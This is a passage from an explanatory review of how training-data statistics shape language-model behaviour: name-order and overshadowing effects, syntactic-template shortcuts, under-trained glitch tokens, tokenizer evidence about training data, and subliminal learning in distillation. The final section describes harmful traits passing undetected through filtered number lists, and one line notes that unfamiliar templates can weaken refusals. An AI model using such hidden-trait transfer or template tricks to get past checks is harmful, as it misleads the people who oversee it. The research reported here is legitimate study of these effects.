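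He and colleagues then ran the test on thousands of facts from Wikidata, a public database, using the larger OLMo2-32B. They called a name common if it occurred at least 100,000 times in the corpus and rare if it occurred fewer than 1,000 times. In one set of 1,005 marriages between a common name and a rare one, the model recognised 70.9% when the question put the common name first, but only 45.0% when it put the rare name first. When both names were common, the order made no significant difference (66.6% and 67.3%). The effect was smaller for siblings, and for places that share a border it was not significant with the rarest names.

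He and colleagues suggest that the model learns the order from the text, since famous people are more often the subject of a sentence and the subject usually comes first. Part of the gap may instead arise because the model is more likely to answer yes after a famous name. That would produce the same pattern, because the statements were all true and the model got credit for answering yes to any of up to 36 combinations of the two people's names.

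### The overshadowing law

In these tests, the model could only fail by not recognising a fact. When it has to produce an answer, it can also give a more common fact instead of the right one. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a Qwen model to name a very famous African researcher in machine learning, and it named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. The words "machine learning" had influenced the answer more than "African" had. They call this knowledge overshadowing, and they found that it happens even when every statement in the training data is true.

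Their law describes how it depends on frequency. It concerns two groups of training statements that share most of their wording but differ in one detail and in the answer. One of their examples uses a proverb. The common statements complete "Actions speak louder than" with "words". The rare ones first give an instruction to end the quote with "thoughts", and complete it that way. If there are m common statements and n rare ones, then

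P = m/n

R = HR/RR

R(P) = α log(P/Pc)

P is the relative popularity of the common statements. HR, the hallucination rate, is the probability that the model gives the common answer ("words") to the rare prompt, where that answer is wrong. RR, the recall rate, is the probability that it gives the common answer to the common prompt, where that answer is right. R is HR divided by RR. It is 0 if the model never gives the common answer to the rare prompt, and 1 if the model ignores the detail that distinguishes the two prompts. α and Pc come from fitting the formula to data. α sets how fast R rises, and Pc is the popularity at which the fitted line crosses zero.

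As an illustration with invented constants, let α be 0.2 and Pc be 2, and use natural logarithms. If the corpus has 500 common statements and 50 rare ones, P is 10 and

R = 0.2 × ln(10/2) = 0.32.

If the model completes the ordinary proverb correctly 95% of the time, it will wrongly write "words" in about 0.32 × 95% = 31% of the cases that call for "thoughts". With 5,000 common statements, P is 100, R rises to 0.78, and the error rate becomes 74%, even though the rare statements are still in the training text and are just as true. With these constants, R would reach 1 at a popularity of about 300 to 1, so the formula can hold only over a limited range.

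Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sentences made of random tokens, with values of P between 2 and 100, and found that R rose linearly with the logarithm of P, as predicted. R also rose with the length of the shared wording relative to the distinguishing detail, and with model size. They then used the fitted lines to predict error rates for models they had fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary English. On average, the predictions were off by 8% of the actual rate.

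This is good evidence that competition between facts can cause errors, because the experimenters controlled the frequencies. The law is harder to apply to a real corpus, where people state the same fact in many ways and it may have several competitors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure popularity precisely in such text. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the finding that bigger models overshadow more may not extend to today's systems.

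### How often the wrong answer is the better-known one

If a model favours popular facts over rare ones, its wrong answers should tend to name well-known people and places. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, tested this with questions about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured the popularity of a person or place by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. Depending on the topic, about 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones. In about 20% to 40% of the errors, the wrong answer appeared with the question's subject in more Wikipedia articles than the right answer did. For instance, the model might name a film's producer instead of its director.

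The range of 40% to 70% is less striking than it sounds. If the wrong answers were about as popular as the right ones, roughly half of them would be more popular just by chance. The typical (median) popularity differs greatly between the three topics:

| For the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median popularity of the correct answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
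| Median popularity of GPT-3.5's answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |

The pull towards popular answers is clear for birthplaces, where GPT-3.5 did worst and kept naming the same cities, with only about 13 different wrong answers for every 100 errors. For songs the difference in popularity is small, but for films the typical wrong answer was a more obscure director than the right one. Ni and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational and that they had to use Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data. The models often gave these wrong answers with high confidence, which a later section covers.

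### Facts the model lacks and facts it cannot reach

When a model names a big city instead of a player's real birthplace, it may never have learned the birthplace, in which case a common city is a sensible guess. Or it may have learned the birthplace, but a stronger association overrides it. The wrong answer can be the same in both cases, but the remedy differs. A model that lacks the fact needs more data, while one that has it may only need a different question or more time to reason.

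Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that some errors of the first kind are unavoidable for a pretrained model that predicts its corpus well. The proof covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can infer from other facts. They define the singleton rate as the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

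Even a model that remembers every fact it saw once will have missed others, and the share of facts seen only once indicates how many. This idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the butterflies in a net belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is also about a fifth. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday mentions in a corpus are of birthdays that appear only once, about a fifth of birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthday was not in the corpus. A model could avoid mistakes by always answering "I don't know", but it would predict the corpus badly, because most texts that bring up a birthday go on to give a date.

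In full, the theorem states that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for birthdays, and N is the number of training statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training data in a certain overall sense. For a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million statements and a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is

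0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − 0 = 0.180, or 18%.

With only 10,000 statements, the third term alone is 0.9 and the bound is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model with an error rate close to the singleton rate is possible, so repeated facts need not cause errors. The bound applies to models before post-training, which can train them to answer "I don't know". The theorem treats each fact as independent of the others, so it cannot explain why a wrong answer would be a popular one.

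Recent evidence suggests that the strongest models now fail more often because they cannot recall a fact than because they never encoded it, at least on the facts researchers have tested. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates these two kinds of failure. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts in the test, but they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered directly and 11–12% when they could reason first. Failures of recall were more common for less popular facts, and also depended on the direction of the question, much as in the experiment with marriages. In the Gemma 3 family, they made up a larger share of errors in larger models.

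These results show that a model can fail to use what it has learned, but they don't show that a more common fact got in the way. Zhang and colleagues tested that more directly with a method that weakens the competitor. It runs the question twice, the second time with a key word such as "African" hidden, and scores each candidate answer by

log p(answer | full question) − log p(answer | question with the word hidden)

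Suppose the model gives Bengio a probability of 30% with the full question and 40% with the word hidden, and gives an African researcher 10% and 1%. Bengio scores ln(0.30/0.40) = −0.29 and the African researcher scores ln(0.10/0.01) = 2.3, so the method picks the African researcher. On questions about the dates of invented events, the method raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 41.4% to 65.0% without further training. It considers only tokens with at least 1% of the probability of the most likely token, so the right answers it recovered must already have been available to the model, with more common answers outranking them. For the 35% of questions it still got wrong, the right answer may have been outranked in the same way, or it may not have been available to the model.

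A model can also learn that two names go together without learning how they are related. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria. One version of the training text stated each fact outright in ten different wordings. The other version conveyed it indirectly, for example by saying that Copperton is coloured green, that other cities have other colours, and that the capital of Andoria is green. In the indirect version, Copperton appeared with Andoria no more often than the other cities did.

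Both versions of Llama 3 8B answered simple questions about the facts perfectly. But the model trained on the plain statements was about as likely to write "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". On questions that require combining two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, it was right 38.8% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the model trained on the indirect text. Zhang, Li and Wu then undid the fine-tuning in one group of layers at a time. The model trained on the plain statements depended mainly on its middle layers to answer simple questions, but on the lowest third of its layers to answer multiple-choice questions about the same facts.

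## Sentence templates and rare tokens

Besides associations between names and facts, models learn patterns from the form of a text, such as its grammar and its division into tokens. A model may use a sentence's grammar as a cue to its topic, and it may misread a word whose token rarely appeared in training.

### Grammar as a clue to the subject

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, asked a language model "Where is Paris located?" and it answered "France". It gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense but has the same sequence of parts of speech: adverb, verb, name, past participle. A sequence that recurs often in a body of text is a syntactic template. Shaib and colleagues call a template spuriously predictive if it is much more common in one subject area than in the data as a whole:

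P(template | subject area) ≫ P(template)

If nearly all questions that use this template are about geography, a model can answer them from the template and the place name alone. It may then also answer "France" when someone uses the same template to ask what people eat in Paris.

The researchers compared five wordings of each prompt. The exact wording comes from training, and three others keep its template. Of these, the synonym wording also keeps the meaning ("Whereabouts is Paris situated?"), the antonym wording changes the meaning ("Where is Paris undefined?"), and the nonsense wording fills the template with random words. The fifth wording, the paraphrase, keeps the meaning but not the template ("Can you tell me where to find Paris?").

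For a controlled test, they took facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what someone's occupation is, and gave each kind of fact its own template. For countries, the sentence said that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the country. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on 21,606 such examples, then asked for the facts again, using either the right template or one that belonged to another kind of fact. Each cell shows the accuracy with the fact's own template, then with another's:

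| Wording | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B | OLMo-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |
| Nonsense | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |

With the exact, synonym and antonym wordings, accuracy was 0.90–0.94 with the fact's own template and mostly fell by 0.4 to 0.5 with another template. The largest model was no less affected than the smallest. Nonsense wordings scored 0.28 or less throughout, including in versions of the models without post-training, so the models relied on the template only when the sentence around it was more or less normal English. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore a striking but atypical example, at least in this test.

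The wording of the antonym versions partly explains their high scores, so the scores are weaker evidence that the models ignored meaning than they seem. For countries, the antonym version describes the place as lacking "a superficial detachment" from the country, which is close to saying that the two are connected.

The fall in accuracy with another template is also hard to interpret. Shaib and colleagues deliberately made the sentences neutral, so that no word would indicate the subject. This left the template as the main sign of which fact a sentence was about. In one test item, the model had to complete the statement that the United Kingdom has a fundamental association with something. It wrote "England", which the sentence does not rule out, but the expected answer was "London". The experiment is good evidence that models readily learn to use a template as a cue, but weaker evidence about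 ordinary questions, whose words usually make clear what the person wants to know.

### The same test on finished models

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the effect in models they had not trained. They used prompts from FlanV2, a collection of fixed-template training examples that was part of OLMo-2's post-training data. One task was to say whether a tweet was positive, negative or neutral. Another was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as in SNLI.

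They had no record of which template went with which example in training, so they used the model's answers instead. If the model got an example right with a template's exact wording, they counted the template as familiar for that example, and otherwise as unfamiliar. They then tried the other wordings. The cells show accuracy with familiar templates, then with unfamiliar ones:

| Model | Tweets, synonym | Tweets, nonsense | Sentence pairs, synonym | Sentence pairs, nonsense |
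|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.33 → 0.31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 | 0.63 → 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.60 → 0.56 |

GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms roughly halved on both tasks. Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy barely changed on the sentence pairs, which Shaib and colleagues take as a sign that the model had memorised the examples.

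Some of these gaps would appear even if templates played no part. The familiar templates are defined as those with which the model had just answered correctly, and a model that gets a question right will usually get it right again after a small change of wording. The samples also look small, since all of Llama's scores for tweets with familiar templates are multiples of one sixth. It is also unclear why GPT-4o does twice as well on sentence pairs with nonsense instructions as with sensible ones.

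The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models. Both experiments concern templates in fine-tuning data, so they don't show how strongly the templates of ordinary web pages affect a model. Shaib and colleagues found that unfamiliar templates could also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. They recommend more varied sentence structures within each subject area of the training data.

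### How a vocabulary entry goes unused

Before a model can learn any template, software called a tokenizer has to cut the text into tokens. Most developers build the tokenizer's vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size, often 100,000 entries or more.

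Developers usually build the tokenizer's vocabulary before they train the model, using a smaller sample of text. If a string is common in that sample but rare in the training corpus, it gets a vocabulary entry that almost never appears in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call such entries under-trained tokens. Others call them glitch tokens, because models behave oddly when these tokens appear in their input. The paper's title refers to the best-known one, " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a leading space).

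*Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023) reports that GPT-4 wrote "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" when users asked it to repeat the string. The string may come from the name of a Reddit user who posted 163,477 times in a forum where people count upwards together. That many posts would be enough to give the name its own token. If a later corpus left out the forum, the token would hardly appear in it.

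A vocabulary also keeps the intermediate tokens from its merges. The GPT-2 vocabulary has an entry for the username "TheNitromeFan" and another for "TheNitrome", which is of little use once the longer token exists. Sometimes a single document is enough to put an odd token in the vocabulary. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, published the text they used to build its tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo could trace several odd tokens to their source. A long run of mock Latin came from a file that demonstrated how long a variable name can be in Java, and some Swiss German words came from a list of solutions to a word game. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that variable names and their parts make up 44% of the under-trained tokens in a smaller StarCoder2 model, and attributes this to large code repositories that repeat the same names.

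The model receives each token as an embedding rather than as letters. An embedding is a list of numbers that training adjusts until they reflect how the token is used. If a token never appeared in training, its embedding contains no information about its spelling or meaning, so the model misreads it. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o often replaced such a token with something else and then could not tell the two apart, or fell into endless repetition.

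### Detecting under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo's method uses the embeddings to find suspicious tokens, then checks them by prompting the model. It first tests the tokenizer by converting each vocabulary entry to text and back into tokens. If this does not return the original entry, no ordinary text can produce that entry, and the method sets it aside. It also sets aside fragments of characters, which are hard to put in a prompt.

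The next step ranks the remaining tokens by the length of their input embeddings (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers). Most models use input embeddings to read tokens and a separate table of embeddings to predict them. During training, a token's input embedding changes only when the token appears in the input, apart from weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step. An unseen token's input embedding therefore stays at its small starting values or shrinks towards zero, so the tokens with the shortest embeddings are the most suspicious.

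Some models use the same table for reading and predicting, and there the method needs a different measure. At every training step, the optimiser lowers the scores of tokens that did not come next. Tokens that never come next all receive nearly the same push, so their embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo take some entries known to be unused, such as placeholders that developers reserve for later, and average their embeddings to get a reference vector u. For each token's embedding e, they compute

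distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| × |u|)

The distance is 0 if e points in the same direction as u and 1 if the two are at right angles, so small distances are suspicious.

Finally, the method tests the most suspicious 2% of tokens by prompting the model. Each prompt repeats a token in a way that would make the model very likely to predict it next if it were a normal token. If the model gives the token a probability below 1% in every version of the prompt, the method counts the token as confirmed.

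Because OLMo v1.7's training data are public, Land and Bartolo could compare their embedding measures with how often each token had appeared in training. The two correlated closely, from unseen tokens to the most common ones. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191 as under-trained. Testing only the 993 most suspicious tokens had found 175, or 92% as many, with about a fiftieth of the tests.

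They applied the method to more than 20 models, including these:

| Model | Entries in the vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Confirmed share of the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 49,152 | 968 | 128 | 0.26% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
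| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

GPT-NeoX has very few under-trained tokens because its developers built the tokenizer and trained the model on the same dataset. OLMo uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and has more than ten times as many. Likewise, GPT-J has three times as many as GPT-2 XL, whose tokenizer it uses. This supports the explanation that under-trained tokens come mainly from a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. The mismatch doesn't explain every difference, since the two Gemma models share a tokenizer but their counts differ by a factor of four. For Qwen1.5, the prompts confirmed that 83% of the tokens tested were under-trained, so there were probably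 many more below the 2% cut-off.

The method needs the model's weights, so Land and Bartolo could test closed models only by asking them to repeat strings likely to cause problems. For Claude 2, they chose long tokens from its published tokenizer that were contained in even longer ones. Some of these caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, which seems to use a different tokenizer.

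Even with open weights, the method can miss tokens that cause trouble in normal use but pass the strict repetition test. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) instead searches for clusters of similar embeddings, but found an average of only 63% of the glitch tokens across eight models. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) searches for tokens that make the model most uncertain about what comes next, which avoids assumptions about how the embeddings look.

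### Current models

Tokens that models cannot handle properly are still common. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every vocabulary entry of ten open models, including recent ones. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. By this standard, Qwen3.8-27B has 29,451 glitch tokens (12% of its vocabulary), Gemma-4-31B has 36,045 (14%) and GLM-4.7-Flash has 20,444 (13%).

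The count for Llama 3.1 8B is 22,026, about 40 times what Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B. This does not mean that the problem has grown, because a model that receives a word as a single token can use it correctly and still miscount its letters. Excluding the tokens that failed only the counting task would lower the counts by 15% to 29%, and the model may be able to use many of the rest correctly but not spell them.

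Still, many of these tokens cause errors in practical tasks. Tang and colleagues sampled these tokens from five models and tested whether each model could answer questions about a name containing the token, copy it exactly and complete it in code. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 71% of the tokens. One model described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, but correctly described it as a library of icons when the name was written "fort awesome".

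The space changes how the tokenizer splits the name, which suggests that the model had learned about the library but the single token did not retrieve that information. Tang and colleagues use this to repair glitch tokens. Their program replaces each known glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, without changing the model. With the best replacement for each token, this fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average. They also tried deleting the glitch tokens' merge rules from the tokenizer in two models, but in both this broke more tokens than it repaired. For example, removing the rule for "rastructure" also stopped the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure", a word the model had handled well.

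Developers can prevent some under-trained tokens by building the tokenizer on text that resembles the training corpus, as Land and Bartolo recommend. The choice of vocabulary entries also matters. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers built on the same corpus and found far fewer under-trained tokens in the one that used the last tenth of its vocabulary for multi-word phrases.

### What odd tokens reveal about undisclosed text

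Most leading developers say little about their training data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, for example, mentions only trillions of tokens of text "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". But the model's vocabulary is public, and it extends GPT-4o's. Soon after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, Chinese speakers noticed that many of its longest Chinese tokens were phrases from pornography and gambling sites. Experts told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had probably not cleaned the data well enough.

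In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), six experts labelled all the tokens of more than two Chinese characters and classed 773 (47%) as pollution, including 459 about gambling and 219 about adult content. The share depends on the labelling. In another version of the paper, gambling and pornography account for "more than 23%" of these tokens rather than more than 40%. The older GPT-4 vocabulary had no such tokens, and an automatic detector found only 48 (1%) in Qwen's and 17 (0.2%) in DeepSeek's.

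GPT-4o could repeat 96% of normal Chinese tokens but only 54% of the polluted ones, and it could explain 88% of the normal tokens but only 44% of the polluted ones. GPT-4.1 did about as badly. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary splits the same phrases into several shorter tokens, repeated all of them correctly. This again suggests that the vocabulary entries cause the failures.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the phrases occur in the pretraining text but hardly ever in the text used for later training. One news page in mC4, a public web corpus, contains the name of a gambling game 67 times, with spam above and below the ordinary news. In *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) found some support for Zhang and colleagues' suggestion in the weights of gpt-oss. Finke counted about 936 tokens that have very short embeddings and probably never appeared in training.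 But many of the Chinese spam tokens have unusually long embeddings, and GPT-5, which uses the same vocabulary, could translate some of these tokens. Finke concludes that these models did train on phrases from adult websites, though the phrases may have come from elsewhere, such as lists of terms to block. A reader objected that an embedding's length depends on several things, so length alone cannot show whether the models trained on the phrases.

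Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate how much of this text there was. Byte-pair encoding adds common strings before rare ones, so a token's position in the vocabulary indicates how frequent it was. They fitted a curve of the form

frequency = a × (position)ᵇ

to public corpora, where b is negative. When they tried the method on mC4, it put the polluted share of the Chinese text at 3.1%, compared with a true figure of 2.1%. For GPT-4o, they looked at the name of a Japanese adult film actress, at position 185,946, and estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training text. As a check, they mixed such pages into a public corpus at that rate and built a new tokenizer, which put the name at position 181,497.

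Their most quotable result, that the name appears 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello", is probably a mistake. The greeting is at position 188,633, so close to the name that the curve should give the two nearly the same frequency. But the formula they cite multiplies frequency by token length, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two. Most of the 2.6 ratio seems to come from this difference in length.

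A more basic limit is that a vocabulary reflects the text used to build the tokenizer, which can differ from the model's training corpus. Under-trained tokens exist because of this difference. A spam token shows that the tokenizer's sample contained spam, but we need other evidence, such as whether the model can use the token, to tell whether the spam stayed in the corpus.

Tokens that a model almost never sees in training end up with similar embeddings, so a tight group of tokens can mean that the training corpus contained either a lot of a certain kind of text or very little. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) looked for groups of tokens with similar embeddings in the table that Gemma 2 uses to predict tokens. The tightest group consisted of words with the long s (ſ), a letter that English printers gave up around 1800. Miyashita infers that Google trained the model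 on a large volume of old books. But Land and Bartolo had found that tokens with this letter were among the under-trained ones in the first Gemma models, so the group could equally mean that the corpus contained very little text of this kind.

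## Traits passed on through text that looks meaningless

Every pattern described so far has a recognisable source in the training text, such as a pronoun that often follows "nurse" or a template that recurs in questions about geography. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a case where the text seems to have no such source. They told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on those lists, and it too tended to name the owl as its favourite animal. They call this subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data with no apparent connection to the trait. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

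### The experiment and its controls

The effect occurs in distillation, where developers train a "student" model to imitate the output of a "teacher", often to get a cheaper model for the same job. The researchers make a teacher by fine-tuning an ordinary model or giving it a standing instruction such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards every answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers. The researchers fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on usually about 10,000 of the filtered lists, then ask it for its favourite animal in many wordings. They train a control student the same way on numbers from a model that had no instruction, so any difference between the two students must come from the teacher's trait.

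In the original study, GPT-4.1 nano named the owl about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards. Teachers that wrote computer code or chains of thought also passed on their traits. Some teachers passed on harmful traits. One had learned to write insecure code, a kind of training that can make a model give malicious advice on other subjects too. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but its students still gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for control students. One of these answers is quoted in the headline of a news report by Hughes (2026), *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

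Other researchers have reproduced the effect, but not consistently. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the animal experiment, then added preferences for politicians and actors, and chess moves as training data. In the most extreme result, Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favored him, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But the same model became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored them. Chess moves had a weaker effect than numbers, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect with either.

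### Searching the data for the trait

Cloud and colleagues tried to detect the trait in the filtered data by reading samples and by asking language models to classify them, but neither method worked reliably. Putting the examples in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, did not produce the preference.

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, to distinguish a trait teacher's number lists from control lists. Given one list of each kind, it would rank them correctly 53% of the time, barely above chance. They conclude that no specific number produces the preference. But a weak signal spread over many numbers could also explain the probe's score. Like the 51:49 skew discussed earlier, a difference that is barely detectable in one list can add up over 10,000 lists.

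An experiment by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, supports this reading. They counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies, so neither the order of the numbers nor the prompt carried any information. In three small Pythia models, students trained on the random draws still acquired 40–92% of the preference that the teacher's real lists produced. In OLMo models with a billion parameters, the figure was only 5–36%. Earlier studies of larger assistants had shuffled a teacher's numbers across its answers, which keeps the frequencies but destroys the order, and found that this removed most of the effect. How much of the signal lies in the frequencies therefore seems to vary between models.

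Traits can also pass through paraphrases of ordinary prose, not just through numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) used a teacher model that preferred a particular animal to paraphrase text, and strictly filtered the paraphrases for faithfulness to the original. Training on them raised the student's preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text contradicted that preference. Such paraphrases are closer to web text than lists of numbers are, and a reader would see only accurate rewordings.

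### Why imitation pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why unrelated data can pass on a trait. If teacher and student start from the same weights (the model's parameters), a small step towards imitating the teacher on any input cannot move the student away from the teacher's trait.

A model with only two weights, a and b, shows why. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait by raising a by 0.5. On some unrelated input, the model's output rises by 0.1 for each unit of a and by 1 for each unit of b, so the teacher's output is 0.05 higher than the student's. To close the gap, gradient descent changes each of the student's weights in proportion to its influence on the output. With a learning rate of 1, it raises b by 0.05 and a by 0.005. Most of the change is in b, which is unrelated to the trait, but a has also moved toward the teacher's value.

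On another input, raising the weight a might lower the output by 0.1 per unit. The teacher's output is then 0.05 lower than the student's, so training lowers the student's output, partly by raising a, again by 0.005. The sign of a's effect on the output does not matter because it enters the calculation twice, first when the change in the teacher's weights changes its output, and again when training uses the difference in output to adjust the student's weights.

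The general version has the same steps. Let d be the direction in which the teacher's weights moved and ε the size of that move. J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. Then

change in the teacher's output ≈ ε J d

student's step = η ε Jᵀ J d

overlap of the student's step with d = η ε |J d|² ≥ 0

Here η is the student's learning rate. The overlap is a square multiplied by positive numbers, so it cannot be negative. If the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student imitates, the overlap is zero and the student learns nothing about the trait.

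The argument only works if the teacher and student start from the same weights, because the same J has to appear in both steps. In a student with different starting weights, raising a might lower an output that it raised in the teacher. Copying the teacher would then lower a and move the student away from the trait. The theorem also assumes that both models take a single, very small step and that the student imitates the teacher's outputs in full, whereas real students take many steps on a filtered sample of text. The theorem gives only a direction, so it can't predict whether a preference will rise by one percentage point or by 50.

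Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied how a teacher network passes a trait to a student over many training steps. They used small networks that recognise handwritten digits, each with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned from labelled digits. The student had the same starting weights as the teacher and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on random noise alone. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

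At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of the student's training with the direction that would improve its digit recognition. The two were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the component that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. A very weak alignment can therefore have a large effect if it persists. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of alignment mathematically for this network. They also find that noise works better than structured images because it activates more of the network that the two tasks share.

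### Students with a different base model

Cloud and colleagues found that traits generally failed to transfer between models with independent starting weights, as the theorem would suggest. Tang, Anand and Paulo have since shown that this is a strong tendency and not a rule. They used the number experiment on pairs of base models (models without post-training) that differ in known ways. For each pair they tried many training settings, and counted the students that named the target animal with a higher probability than every control student:

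| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, pretraining text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
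| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

All of these shares are well above chance. But the typical gain is tiny when the starting weights differ, even though the table leaves out students that did not beat the controls. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text, so a developer might notice that something was wrong.

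Tang and colleagues also tried a richer kind of distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage in this setup. The probabilities can include one for "bear" even if no text in the experiment mentions an animal. When the researchers left animal names out of a version of the loss that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, transfer dropped sharply.

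### Entangled tokens

The theorem does not identify what in the numbers carries the preference. *It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, proposed that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of one also raises that of the other. A model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens but represents its next prediction with only a few thousand numbers, so it cannot adjust every token's probability independently. On this account, a teacher that prefers owls gives "owl" a higher probability, which slightly raises the probability of "087" as well. "087" then appears a little more often in the lists, and training on them makes the student more likely to produce both "087" and "owl".

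Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loves the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%, without fine-tuning. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also more frequent in that animal's lists than in the others. But when Zur and colleagues stopped the teacher from using tokens with a probability below 5%, which should exclude most entangled numbers, GPT-4.1 nano still picked the owl about 28% of the time, down from 60%.

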